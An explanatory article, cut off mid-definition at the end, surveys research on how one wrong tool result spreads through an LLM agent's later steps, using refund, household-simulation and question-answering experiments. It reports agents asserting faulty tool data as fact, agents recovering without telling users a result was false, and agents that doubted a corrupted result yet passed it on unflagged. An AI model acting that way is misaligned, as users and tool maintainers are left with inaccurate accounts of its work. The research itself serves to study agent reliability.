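# How One Wrong Tool Result Spreads Through an AI Agent's Later Steps

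## What it means for a wrong tool result to spread

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. A tool may be a web search, a database lookup, a shell command or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run business software, and a single task can take hundreds of calls. Some of the results will be wrong. The harm a wrong result does depends on how the agent carries it into later steps.

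### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user.

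Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a result that arrived at step 2 is still there, word for word, at step 20. The exception is when the conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. Compaction could in principle remove a wrong value, or keep the value but remove the tool call that produced it.

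Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of agents in e-commerce workflows, write the cycle as three equations:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the agent A uses the user's query q, the history so far hₜ and the set of tools T to pick an action aₜ. The environment E then returns an observation oₜ. The sign ⊕ means that the action and observation are appended to the history, which the agent reads at the next step. The full sequence of messages, calls and results is the trajectory. No term in the third equation depends on whether the observation is true, so a wrong price enters the history in the same way as a correct one.

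### Silent errors and explicit failures

When a tool breaks, the failure is often explicit, such as a timeout or an error code, and the agent can react to it. Zhang and colleagues define a silent error as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the expected format and carries no failure signal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the typical case, a well-formed response with status code 200 (the web's code for success) and a wrong number.

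Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave language models a broken calculator that returned wrong answers without warning, such as 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models' accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved with no calculator, because they tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest, but the experiment isolates the problem well because the models could often do the sum themselves and still deferred to the tool.

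In more recent tests, agents treat explicit errors and silently wrong values very differently. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, reports that agents never passed an explicit error message as an argument to a later call, but did pass on silently wrong values as if they were established facts. Explicit failures still caused problems, since agents sometimes kept searching for tools that would use the output the failed call should have produced. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, call the other pattern "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, neither retries nor flags it, and builds an answer on it. They injected nine types of fault into 2,100 runs, and 6% to 26% of the runs, depending on the agent, ended with a wrong answer asserted as fact.

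### One wrong price, step by step

In an invented example, a customer has returned an order and wants a refund. The order cost 84 dollars and the shop keeps a 6-dollar return fee, so the correct refund is 78 dollars. But the order lookup gives the price as 48 dollars.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | The wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | Total: 48 dollars | Delivered |
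| 2 | Subtracts the fee and writes that the refund is 42 dollars | Nothing (no tool call) | First used |
| 3 | Calls the refund tool with 42 dollars | Success | Turned into a lasting effect |
| 4 | Emails the customer about the 42 dollars | Sent | A further lasting effect |
| 5 | Opens the payment record to close the case | Card charge: 84 dollars | Contradicted |
| 6 | Writes a closing message | Nothing | Depends on the agent |

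The customer is now 36 dollars short, even though every tool after step 1 worked properly and the subtraction was right. By step 3, 48 no longer appears in the agent's calls, but the error remains in the 42 calculated from it. Someone searching the refund log for 48 would find nothing.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts such derived values when identifying the first use, so the first use here falls at step 2, not at the payment. An agent uses a fact when the content of a message or the arguments of a call depend on it; fetching more information about the order does not count. For customer-service databases, the paper also sets conditions for a contradiction and defines exactly when one occurs. Here the payment record is counterevidence, a trustworthy observation that is enough to show that 48 is wrong, only because it concerns the same order and the card paid the whole price.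 If the customer had paid part of a larger total with a gift card, the card charge alone would not show that 48 is wrong.

### What can become of the wrong value

The effect of the wrong 48-dollar price depends on the customer's request. If the customer had written only to change the delivery address, the agent would still look up the order and receive the wrong price, but no later step would depend on it. He et al. separate these runs from the others, which makes sense because an agent that had no reason to use the value has neither resisted the error nor been misled by it.

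Or suppose the agent must check whether the order is under the 100-dollar limit for refunds without a manager's approval. Using the wrong price doesn't change the outcome, because 48 and 84 are both under the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case among their e-commerce tasks, where average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds are both above a 60-second threshold.

The order of the steps also matters. If the agent opens the payment record before it works out the refund, the contradiction comes before use, because both prices are in its context when it first needs one. Even then, nothing in the loop forces the agent to notice the conflict or choose the better source, and He and colleagues recorded runs in which agents relied on the wrong value with the refutation already in their context. In the table, the contradiction comes after use, when the money and the email have already gone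 out. If the agent closes the case after step 4, it never sees a contradiction, and the trajectory looks like competent customer service.

A wrong final answer doesn't show how the agent went wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which uses the example of a plausible revenue figure attached to the wrong store, lists several possibilities: the agent may have accepted the first result, checked it against more bad evidence, or obtained the correct value and still drawn the wrong conclusion. The experimenters therefore read whole trajectories, not only the last message.

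### Correcting the belief, the answer and the effect

At step 5 the agent has the true price in front of it, and there are several things it could now put right.

The agent could correct its belief, for example by writing "the order total was 84 dollars, not 48." Belief here means whichever value its latest messages and actions treat as fact. It could correct the answer by giving 78 dollars as the refund due in its closing message. Or it could undo the effect by paying the missing 36 dollars and sending the customer a second email, though it can't remove the first email from the customer's inbox.

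An agent can do one of these without the others. It may remark on the 84 dollars in its reasoning and then report the refund as complete. It may tell the customer that 78 dollars is due when the shop has paid only 42. It may also pay the remaining 36 dollars and never mention that the lookup was wrong. In this last case, called silent recovery, the customer has the right sum, but the shop does not learn that its order lookup is faulty.

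He and colleagues distinguish between changing a stance and repairing an effect. An agent's final statement about a fact is not evidence about the state of the outside world. What counts as recovery therefore depends on which score is used. A test that checks only the closing message could pass the agent that announced 78 dollars and paid 42, while a test that checks only the payments would pass the agent that paid what it owed but didn't mention it.

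### Why the same task must also run without the error

In the example so far, the wrong price has caused every error. Researchers can't assume this in an experiment, because the agent might also make errors that it would have made with the right price, such as misreading the returns policy, picking the wrong customer or stopping too early.

Experimenters use fault injection: they deliberately corrupt one tool result and watch what the agent does next. They compare the outcome with a clean run, the same task without the corruption. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for such tests, records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the responses with exactly one changed. Zhang and colleagues make the comparison by starting every agent from the same recorded history. When that history held the correct value, their ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks, so 17% to 28% failed without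 any planted error.

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 runs after an injected error. How many of those failures the error added depends on how often the agent fails without it. If the agent also fails 50 of 100 clean runs, the error has added 10 failures, and the other 50 would have been expected anyway. If it fails only 5 of 100 clean runs, the error has added 55.

Even the 10 extra failures are uncertain. With 100 independent runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100), or 7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points and includes zero. Detecting a true 10-point gap with the usual 80% probability would take nearly 400 runs on each side.

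In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on 500 software-repair tasks, with ten runs of every set-up. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of an identical set-up. Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. In one pair of trajectories, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first, it searched a single file, inserted its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. No error had been injected into either trajectory. A chance difference in wording spreads through the loop just as a wrong tool result does, because the model reads it before every later decision.

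*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, points out that two runs may have nearly the same success rate and still disagree on many individual tasks. When one clean run is compared with one faulted run, each such disagreement looks as if the error harmed or helped the agent on that task.

A common precaution, used by He and colleagues, is to inject the error only into tasks the agent has already solved without it. This removes tasks the agent can't solve, but it does not necessarily reduce the clean failure rate to zero. If the earlier agent that fails half its clean runs always solves the same half of the tasks, the filter works perfectly, and the injected error caused any failure that follows. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it will still fail half its clean runs on the tasks it has solved once,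 so the filter doesn't help.

Real agents fall in between, and where they fall depends on the tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in all three runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on the same expense-claim task. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five of five attempts.

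In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) ran each task 8 to 13 times without faults and 15 to 25 times with them. They flipped bits in the model's weights rather than giving it wrong tool results, but studying wrong tool results requires the same comparison with clean runs. On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy was 75.6% in clean runs and 71.4% in faulted ones. Without the clean runs, a reader might attribute the entire 28.6% failure rate to the faults. Despite the repeated runs, they write that separating the faults' effects from ordinary variation needs more rigorous statistics.

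### Errors that go away and errors that stay

Calling the lookup again at step 1 might have helped the refund agent, depending on why the lookup returned 48. If the cause was a momentary glitch, the second call would return 84, giving the agent evidence against the first result. If the lookup reads the wrong column of the database, every repeat call would return 48, which would look like confirmation.

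Whether an error persists is therefore a design choice in these experiments, and it changes what they measure. Kaynar and colleagues control persistence as a separate setting. Zhang and colleagues made every injected error a one-off, so the agent can always get the correct value by calling the original tool again with the recorded request. A failure there suggests that the agent did not check, or did not make good use of what it found. It does not show how the agent would handle a tool that is wrong every time. For that case, Zhang and colleagues name other remedies, including an independent source, a substitute tool or a human check.

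Live services can return wrong results that persist when an agent retries. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, the experimenters changed the name of one filter in the documentation they gave agents for nine real APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service). Without a safeguard, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. An agent that repeats such a call with the same wrong filter name will presumably get the same well-formed, useless response.

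In the refund example, if the error is persistent, the agent has to use the payment record to catch it, which works only if that record is independent of the order lookup. If the payment page copies its total from the faulty lookup, it will also show 48 dollars.

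## Household tasks: a mislabelled object and an outdated view

The refund agent in the previous section could catch the wrong price only by opening a second record. An agent that does household tasks has an extra check, because it acts in the place its observations describe. If a tool gives the wrong drawer for a cup, the agent will open that drawer and find no cup. Researchers have studied such errors in ALFRED and ALFWorld, which simulate homes where an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves ordinary objects.

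### A tomato labelled as an apple

Sun and colleagues, who built the broken calculator, also tested a more natural fault in 2024. In ALFRED, a simulated robot follows written instructions such as "place a cooked apple into the sink". They used recordings from FILM, a control system with separate modules. Its object detector lists the objects in the camera image, and its action planner chooses the robot's next move. In their example of a silent error, the detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the planner relies on that label.

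Confusing the tomato with the apple ruins a task that needs one of them, but mislabelling a loaf of bread in the same picture does little harm. Sun and colleagues therefore counted an error as critical only if it was large enough to make the final result worse.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that can read images, received the robot's camera view, the state of its task and the output of one module, and had to accept or reject that output. The test covered 214 detector outputs and 490 planner outputs. The correct answer was to reject a detector output that got an important object wrong and to accept one whose only mistakes were irrelevant to the task. For the planner, it was to reject a suggested move that would fail, for example because an obstacle was in the way.

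Each model received four versions of the prompt. One gave no hint that the tool could be wrong. The other three each added one thing, either a general disclaimer, a confidence score or a checklist of common failures, such as confusing objects of similar shape or colour. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a judge catches most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. Each cell shows the score without step-by-step reasoning on the left and the score with it on the right.

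| Module | Judge | No hint | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | GPT-4o | 43 / 57 | 42 / 55 | 40 / 52 | 44 / 60 |
| Planner | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 / 64 | 55 / 64 | 50 / 62 | 63 / 65 |
| Detector | GPT-4o | 68 / 68 | 68 / 69 | 66 / 66 | 67 / 68 |
| Detector | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 / 67 | 60 / 66 | 56 / 65 | 62 / 66 |

Step-by-step reasoning and the checklist both helped with the planner, but the prompts made almost no difference for the detector. The scores are less impressive than they may look, because a judge that always answers "reject" on an evenly split set scores 67 if F1 counts rejections. It catches every bad output and is right half the time. Both models could often detect mistakes in the detector's outputs, but could not judge whether the mistakes mattered. They rejected many outputs whose mistakes were harmless, and did very badly on outputs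 with no mistakes.

The experiment tested only detection, which Sun and colleagues describe as the first of three problems, followed by identifying the faulty tool and choosing a way to recover. The models judged single moments from finished recordings, and the robot never acted on their judgments. The results therefore don't show how often a wrong label spoiled the task or whether a later observation would have corrected it.

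### When a wrong output meets a correct belief

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked at whether a wrong output then changes the model's own answer. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answers questions about images and can call six tools, including an object detector, a text reader and a depth estimator. It doesn't do household tasks, but a detector can mislabel a tomato in either setting.

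The agent had to commit to an answer just before and just after each tool call. Across 15,782 calls, the answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. It did not change in the remaining 78.3%.

To find out how often the tool was at fault, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had another vision model check the tool outputs against the images, which it could do for 802 of them. In 309 of these, the tool output was wrong and the agent already had the right answer. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 cases (13.9%) and kept the right one in the other 266. They treat the figure as a rough estimate, because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the calls. The wrong output also may not have caused all 43 switches, since extra text of any kind can shift a model's answer.

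A more controlled test found a much stronger effect. It used photographs in which a given object was certainly present and replaced the detector's output with a line of text. When the text reported the object, the model gave a 99.3% probability that the object was visible. When the text reported that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 14.2%. Instructing the model to distrust a tool that contradicts the image raised the probability only to 46.1%.

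The fall to 14% would make sense only if the detector almost never missed a cup. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it can see a cup, so the odds are 99 to 1. If the detector misses one cup in ten, a "no cup" report is at most ten times more likely when there is no cup than when there is one. The report should therefore lower the odds to 9.9 to 1 at worst, which leaves the model still about 91% sure.

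The two results probably differ because the false report in the controlled test directly denied the thing the model was asked about. An ordinary wrong output, such as a box drawn around the wrong part of a picture, may be irrelevant to the answer.

### One outdated observation in ALFWorld

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed an agent to the end of its tasks in ALFWorld, a text version of these household tasks. The agent types commands such as "open cabinet 1" and reads a sentence or two in reply. It was Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from 2025, and could take up to 64 actions per task.

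The agent first did each task normally. Xiao and colleagues then repeated the run, but a quarter of the way through, the harness showed the agent the observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. The house did not change, and every other observation was correct.

For example, an agent opens cabinet 1, then cabinet 2, but the second observation lists the contents of cabinet 1 again. If the soap it needs is in cabinet 2, the agent may leave without it. This error is easier to catch than the wrong refund price, because the text names cabinet 1 when the agent has just opened cabinet 2. However, the agent has to compare the observation with its last action to notice.

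The simplest remedy is a "refresh", one extra look action that returns the true current observation. Xiao and colleagues measured its value by splitting the run into two branches from exactly the same state. The agent received a refresh in one branch and carried on without it in the other. They made the split straight after the outdated observation, and after 1, 2 or 4 further actions.

Let Y⁰ be 1 if the agent completes the task without the refresh and 0 if it fails, and let Yᵐ be the same for the branch with the refresh. The refresh is a rescue (R) or a harm (H) according to these definitions:

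R = 1 if Y⁰ = 0 and Yᵐ = 1, otherwise 0

H = 1 if Y⁰ = 1 and Yᵐ = 0, otherwise 0

Yᵐ − Y⁰ = R − H

The average effect of a refresh is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. A gain of 5 points could mean 5 rescues and no harms in 100 tasks, or 25 rescues and 20 harms. An average success rate does not show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to refresh every time.

The main analysis covers 93 tasks that the agent had solved in its normal run. Given correct observations and no refresh, it solves all 93 again, because the run is an exact replay. After the outdated observation, it solved only 63, so one wrong observation among otherwise correct ones made it fail 30 tasks, or about a third. It solved the other 63 without help, though in some of them it may not have needed the missing observation.

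Refreshing the observation one action later turned 15 of the 30 failed tasks into successes and 4 of the 63 successful ones into failures, a net gain of 11 tasks, or 11.8 percentage points. When the observation had been correct all along, the same refresh turned 6 of the 93 successes into failures. If an extra, accurate observation can make a run fail, some of the 30 failures with an outdated observation may have occurred because the text was different, whether or not the agent believed it.

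### Does it matter when the agent looks again?

An immediate refresh raised success by 7.5 points after an outdated observation (95% interval −3.2 to 18.3) and lowered it by 6.5 points after a correct one, a gap of 14.0 points. With a delay of 1, 2 or 4 actions, the gap was 18.3, 15.1 or 14.0 points, respectively.

These figures are weak evidence for Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the value of a refresh depends on its timing. The largest and smallest gaps differ by only 4 tasks out of 93, and the interval for the immediate refresh alone runs from 2 to 25 points. The data better support a simpler claim, that the refresh still helped four actions after the error.

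The same pattern appeared in a separate set of 89 solved tasks, where the gap ranged from 9.0 to 14.6 points. At a delay of two actions, a refresh added 10.1 points after an outdated observation and subtracted 4.5 after a correct one.

Both sets leave out tasks that the agent failed in its normal run, and the result weakens when Xiao and colleagues put them back. In the first set, which then has 106 tasks, refreshes after an outdated observation produced 17 rescues and 10 harms, while refreshes after a correct observation produced 2 rescues and 6 harms. The gap was 10.4 points, with an interval that starts at zero. In the second set, which then has 100 tasks, the gap was in the same direction but only 4.0 points, with an interval from −5 to 14, so this set alone is not convincing evidence of a real gap.

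### Outdated, missing and correct observations compared

Another 75 tasks allow a comparison between kinds of error. The agent attempted each task under four conditions: a correct observation, an observation from one action earlier, an observation from two actions earlier, and an explicit failure, in which a fixed message said the observation was unavailable. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed without any refresh and with a policy for choosing when to refresh.

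| Observation | Completed, no refresh | Completed, selective refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 | 61 |
| Missing, with a message | 54 | 55 |
| One action out of date | 51 | 52 |
| Two actions out of date | 45 | 52 |

The agent completed 7 fewer tasks when the observation was missing and 16 fewer when it came from two actions earlier, which fits the contrast between explicit failures and silent errors. The one-action case falls between them, but its difference of 3 tasks from the missing observation is too small to mean much. An observation one action old may also lead the agent to correct the error. If the agent opens a cabinet and reads that the cabinet is closed, it is likely to try again.

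The selective policy is a small program called the Causal Intervention Router. Before each possible refresh, it estimates three probabilities: that the agent has received a faulty observation, that the agent will succeed if it carries on, and that the agent will succeed after a refresh. It bases these estimates on signs such as the agent repeating actions or receiving observations that do not match the last command. The router refreshes at most once per task.

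Across the 300 runs, the router raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs that would have failed and causing 2 failures in runs that would have succeeded. Nearly all of the gain came from observations that were two actions out of date. The router never refreshed after a correct observation, so it did no harm in those cases. But a simpler policy, which refreshed about as often and reacted only to signs of a faulty observation, gained 2 points. The interval for the router's 1-point advantage over that policy includes zero.

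### Why a second look helps

The rescues may happen because a refresh gives the agent correct information. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 67 tasks with two variants. One made the same query to the environment but hid the returned text, and the other asked the agent to reconsider its plan without querying the environment.

Four actions after an outdated observation, the full refresh raised success by 13.4 points, the refresh with hidden text by 10.5, and replanning by only 1.5. The full refresh rescued ten tasks, and the refresh with hidden text rescued eight of those ten. On the 65 tasks where both refreshes could run, the difference between them was 3.1 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 10.8.

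So most of the rescues did not depend on the content of the second look. By then the agent had already received several correct observations in reply to its own actions, which may have given it enough information. The extra turn may also have broken up a repetitive pattern. But the request to replan also added text and did almost nothing, so extra text alone does not explain the rescues.

When the observation was correct, immediately asking the agent to replan lowered success by 14.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the full refresh and 6.0 for the refresh with hidden text. An agent that doubts every result would face this drop on every task.

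A different kind of test makes the weak role of content less surprising. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models snapshots of agent tasks, including ALFWorld tasks, and asked separately about the facts and the next action. For the six most accurate models, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came on snapshots where the model had answered every factual question correctly. A model can correctly report where it is and what it holds yet still choose the wrong action, and a correct observation will not fix that.

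The ALFWorld losses also come from a fairly weak agent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with an ordinary agent loop, Qwen3-14B scored 67% on ALFWorld and the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 96%. Xiao and colleagues tested only the older model. A stronger agent would probably lose fewer tasks to one outdated observation, but Xiao and colleagues' experiment can't show how many fewer.

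### How an empty drawer corrects a false location

When a tool reports that a cup is in drawer 3, the agent tests the report in the course of using it, by going to the drawer, opening it and reading what is inside.

A false report that a drawer is empty is harder to expose. The agent has no reason to recheck the drawer, so its later steps won't reveal the error until it has run out of other places to search. The outdated observation from cabinet 1 could cause the same problem if the agent mistook it for a completed search of cabinet 2.

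Agents sometimes keep a wrong value even after seeing evidence that directly contradicts it. How an agent should respond to an empty drawer depends on how much it trusted the report, and a small calculation can quantify this.

Suppose the cup is in one of ten places and the agent considers them equally likely, at 10% each. Then a tool reports "drawer 3". The agent treats the report as 95% reliable, meaning it now gives drawer 3 a probability of 95%. The other nine places share the remaining 5%, or about 0.56% each.

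The agent opens drawer 3 and the cup is not there. It sets drawer 3 to zero and divides each remaining probability by their total:

(0.05 / 9) / 0.05 = 1/9 ≈ 11.1%

The other nine places are equally likely again. The false report led to one wasted trip, and the agent can continue searching as if it had never received the report.

Trusting the report is also sensible before the agent knows whether it is true. Without a report, the agent needs 5.5 trips on average to find a cup that could be in any of ten places. With the report, it needs one trip in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, it wastes one trip and then needs 5 more on average, for a total of 6. The overall average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.25 trips.

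Now suppose the agent treats the report as certain, giving drawer 3 a probability of 1 and every other place 0. When the drawer turns out to be empty, the agent sets drawer 3 to 0 as well. The probabilities now add up to 0, so rescaling them to add up to 1 would mean dividing zero by zero. The agent must revise its beliefs some other way, for instance by discarding the report or deciding that the house contains no cup.

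The problem gets worse if the agent allows that it may have overlooked the cup. Suppose one search in a hundred misses an object that is there. After one failed search, the agent that gave the report a 95% chance of being right gives drawer 3 about a 16% chance of holding the cup, compared with 9.3% for each of the other places. A second look in drawer 3 is reasonable. If that fails too, and the misses are independent, the probability falls to 0.2% and the agent moves on. The agent that was certain gave every other place a probability of zero, so after every failed search it stays certain and concludes that it overlooked the cup.

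### A belief table outside the model

A language model doesn't keep a table of probabilities unless somebody builds one for it. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built one for ALFWorld, as a separate program that the agent can question. The program starts with an equal probability for every place where the game could have put the object. For an object o with a set A(o) of possible places, each place r begins with

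b₀(r) = 1/|A(o)| if r is in A(o), otherwise 0

When the agent finds the object, the program assigns all the probability to that place. When a search fails, the program sets the probability of the searched place to zero and rescales the rest, as in the calculation above. The agent can ask where an object is without using up an action, and it receives a ranked list of places.

The program differs in that it treats every observation as certain, with nothing like the 95% figure. This is safe when observations come directly from the game, because those are true. But if the harness gave it a false sighting of the cup in drawer 3, it would put all the probability on drawer 3, and after finding the drawer empty it would have no probability left to rescale. If the cup was in drawer 3 and the program received a false report that the drawer was empty, it would set the probability of the true location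 to zero, and rescaling the others could never restore it. The rule works well when a search is merely unlucky, but it can't correct for the errors that Xiao and colleagues injected. To do that, it would need an estimate of how often an observation is wrong.

Using true observations, Kumar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Sonnet 4.6 with and without the table. Agents that could query the table scored higher within their action limit, although Sonnet gained little on ALFWorld, where it already solved nearly every task. With the two smaller models, the researchers also tried a version of the table that recorded what the agent had seen but gave no probabilities for unsearched places, and this helped less than the full table.

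Sonnet failed one task because its own expectation about where people keep eggs misled it, much as a confident wrong tool result would. The task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, where the game had placed the egg at the start. Sonnet searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners until it ran out of actions. With the table, it asked for the possible places, checked the likelier ones, asked again and found the egg. The table helped because it listed the garbage can as a real possibility.

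### Picking up the wrong object

Picking up the wrong object changes the house more than opening the wrong drawer does, and in ALFWorld the agent can hold only one object at a time.

Yu and colleagues show a run in which an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 has to put a soap bottle in the toilet. It finds a spray bottle in the third cabinet it opens and puts that in the toilet instead. The environment had named the object correctly, so the mistake was the agent's own. But if a detector had labelled the spray bottle as a soap bottle, the house would have ended up in the same state.

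If the agent had only mistaken the spray bottle for a soap bottle, one correct observation could have fixed the error. But the agent also moved the bottle, so even after correcting its belief, it must pick the bottle up and carry it away, unless something else restores the house.

In this run the agent noticed its mistake and asked for a rollback. The harness had saved a copy of the house and of the agent's history before every action. It restored both to the point just before the agent opened the third cabinet and added a short note on what the agent had seen in the cabinets. The agent opened the third cabinet again, left the spray bottle alone, went to the countertop, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

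Yu and colleagues take this as a case where a written correction could not have undone the damage. A correction could not have moved the spray bottle back, but the task may not have required a rollback. The agent's hand was empty after it put the spray bottle down, and the soap bottle was on a countertop it had not visited. The agent could probably have left the spray bottle where it was and carried on, unless the game counts the extra object as a failure.

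In one failed run, the task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop. The agent, which could hold only one object at a time, first took a hand towel. It tried to clean the towel in the sink and read "Nothing happens." It then went to the countertop, where the right cloth lay, tried to take it, and again read "Nothing happens." The environment gives the same reply to any action that doesn't apply, so the agent couldn't tell from the message that its hand was full. The model that reviewed the run attributed the failure to the sink and the objects.

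The harness then rolled the run back, but to a moment when the agent was already holding the towel, so the obstacle remained and the agent failed again. A later rollback returned the house to its starting state, before the agent had touched the towel, but the notes wrongly listed the correct cloth as something the agent could not pick up. The agent took the towel again on its second action. After nine rollbacks, it had used all 100 of its steps.

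The harness corrected the object in the agent's hand with one sufficiently deep rollback, but the false belief about the cloth survived every rollback because the notes were designed to persist. So a wrong object is harder to fix than a false belief only when something corrects the belief. Here, each failed attempt added another note that repeated the error.

Yu and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9% of the tasks with an ordinary agent loop, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. Without notes, the agent can repeat its mistake after a rollback, and without rollback, it has to deal with whatever it has already changed.

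All of this requires a saved copy to return to. A game can provide one at every step, and Yu and colleagues could also restore files in a computer workspace, but an agent that has sent a payment or an email has no such copy.

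## Question answering: a wrong search passage and a lookup of the wrong item

An agent that answers questions can't inspect the physical world to check the text its tools return. A wrong passage therefore goes uncorrected unless another passage contradicts it or the model learned the correct fact in training. Such an agent also doesn't move objects or send money, so once it corrects its answer, it has nothing else to repair.

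Two experiments from 2026 put a single error into agents that look things up, and their results seem to conflict. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, replaced one search result, and the agents still answered correctly in 87.5% of the judged runs. The other experiment, AgentProp-Bench, is a benchmark of agents that look up weather, calendars and medical records. The first version of its paper, *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026), reported that about 62% of errors that visibly took effect led to a wrong answer. The rewritten version, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), withdrew that figure. In its new measurement, agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, which widens the apparent conflict.

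### A wrong passage in a two-hop question

HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, consists of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. An invented example is "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" The agent must first learn that Steven Spielberg directed the film, then look up Spielberg and read that he was born in Cincinnati. Each step is called a hop, and the second search depends on the result of the first.

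*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a typical agent for these questions. The agent has one tool that returns the titles of matching articles, another that returns an article's full text, and a command that submits the final answer. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two the agent needs and eight distractors.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from runs in which the agent answered correctly. In each run, it replaces one tool output that the answer depended on, then lets the agent continue with tools that work correctly. In the *Jaws* example, the passage about the film might name George Lucas as the director. The agent would look up Lucas, read that he was born in Modesto, California, and answer "Modesto". Everything it read after the first passage would be true. The article on Lucas would leave out *Jaws* without contradicting the claim that he directed it, and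 an agent can easily overlook an omission.

The six types of replacement included missing evidence, obviously irrelevant evidence, and fluent but wrong evidence. For the *Jaws* question, these could be an empty result, a paragraph about bridges, and the passage that names Lucas.

The experiment covered 3,175 altered runs on three models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, recovered in 94% to 98% of cases. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024, recovered in 71% to 78%, so it failed several times as often. The experimenters conclude that robustness depends mainly on the choice of model.

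Part of Llama's deficit may be ordinary unreliability, since a weaker model is more likely to fail a question on a second attempt even with correct evidence.

### Correct answers that never mention the error

In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent gave the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. In 32.7% it recovered and acknowledged the error, and in 12.5% it answered wrongly. So in about 63% of its recoveries, the agent didn't tell the user that a search result had been false.

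The agent may have noticed the false passage, worked around it and not mentioned it. It may instead have found the director's name in another article, or answered from memory, without considering the passage. The 54.8% includes all of these cases, so it isn't the share of runs in which the agent detected an error and didn't report it.

The user who asked about *Jaws* gets "Cincinnati" either way, but the trajectory contains no complaint to alert the search tool's maintainers to the false passage their tool returned. The next agent to receive that passage may be weaker.

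Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice fluent wrong evidence. This goes slightly beyond the contrast between explicit failures and silent errors, because an irrelevant paragraph about bridges is well-formed and carries no error message. The agents seem to have reacted to evidence that fit the question poorly as well as to outright failures, and a passage that names the wrong director fits the question well.

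*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested web search, a code executor and a second language model working as an assistant. In the reverse of silent recovery, some agents openly questioned a corrupted result and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the corrupted answer without warning. Searching trajectories for expressions of doubt would count these runs as caught errors and miss every silent recovery.

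### London's weather, looked up in Manchester

AgentProp-Bench introduces the error in the tool's input. Its 2,000 main tasks use simulated tools and take one to three tool calls each, depending on difficulty. Before the agent's first call runs, the harness swaps one important parameter for another valid value. For example, if the user asks for the weather in London and the agent requests it, the harness might send Manchester instead, and the tool correctly returns the weather in Manchester.

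This is a silent error to the agent. But if the result names the city, the agent can compare that city with the one it requested, much as the ALFWorld agent could notice the contents of cabinet 1 after opening cabinet 2.

The first version of the paper followed each error through three yes-or-no indicators:

S₁ = 1 if the harness changed the agent's planned call, otherwise 0

S₂ = 1 if the changed call ran with a visible effect, such as an altered result or a validation error, otherwise 0

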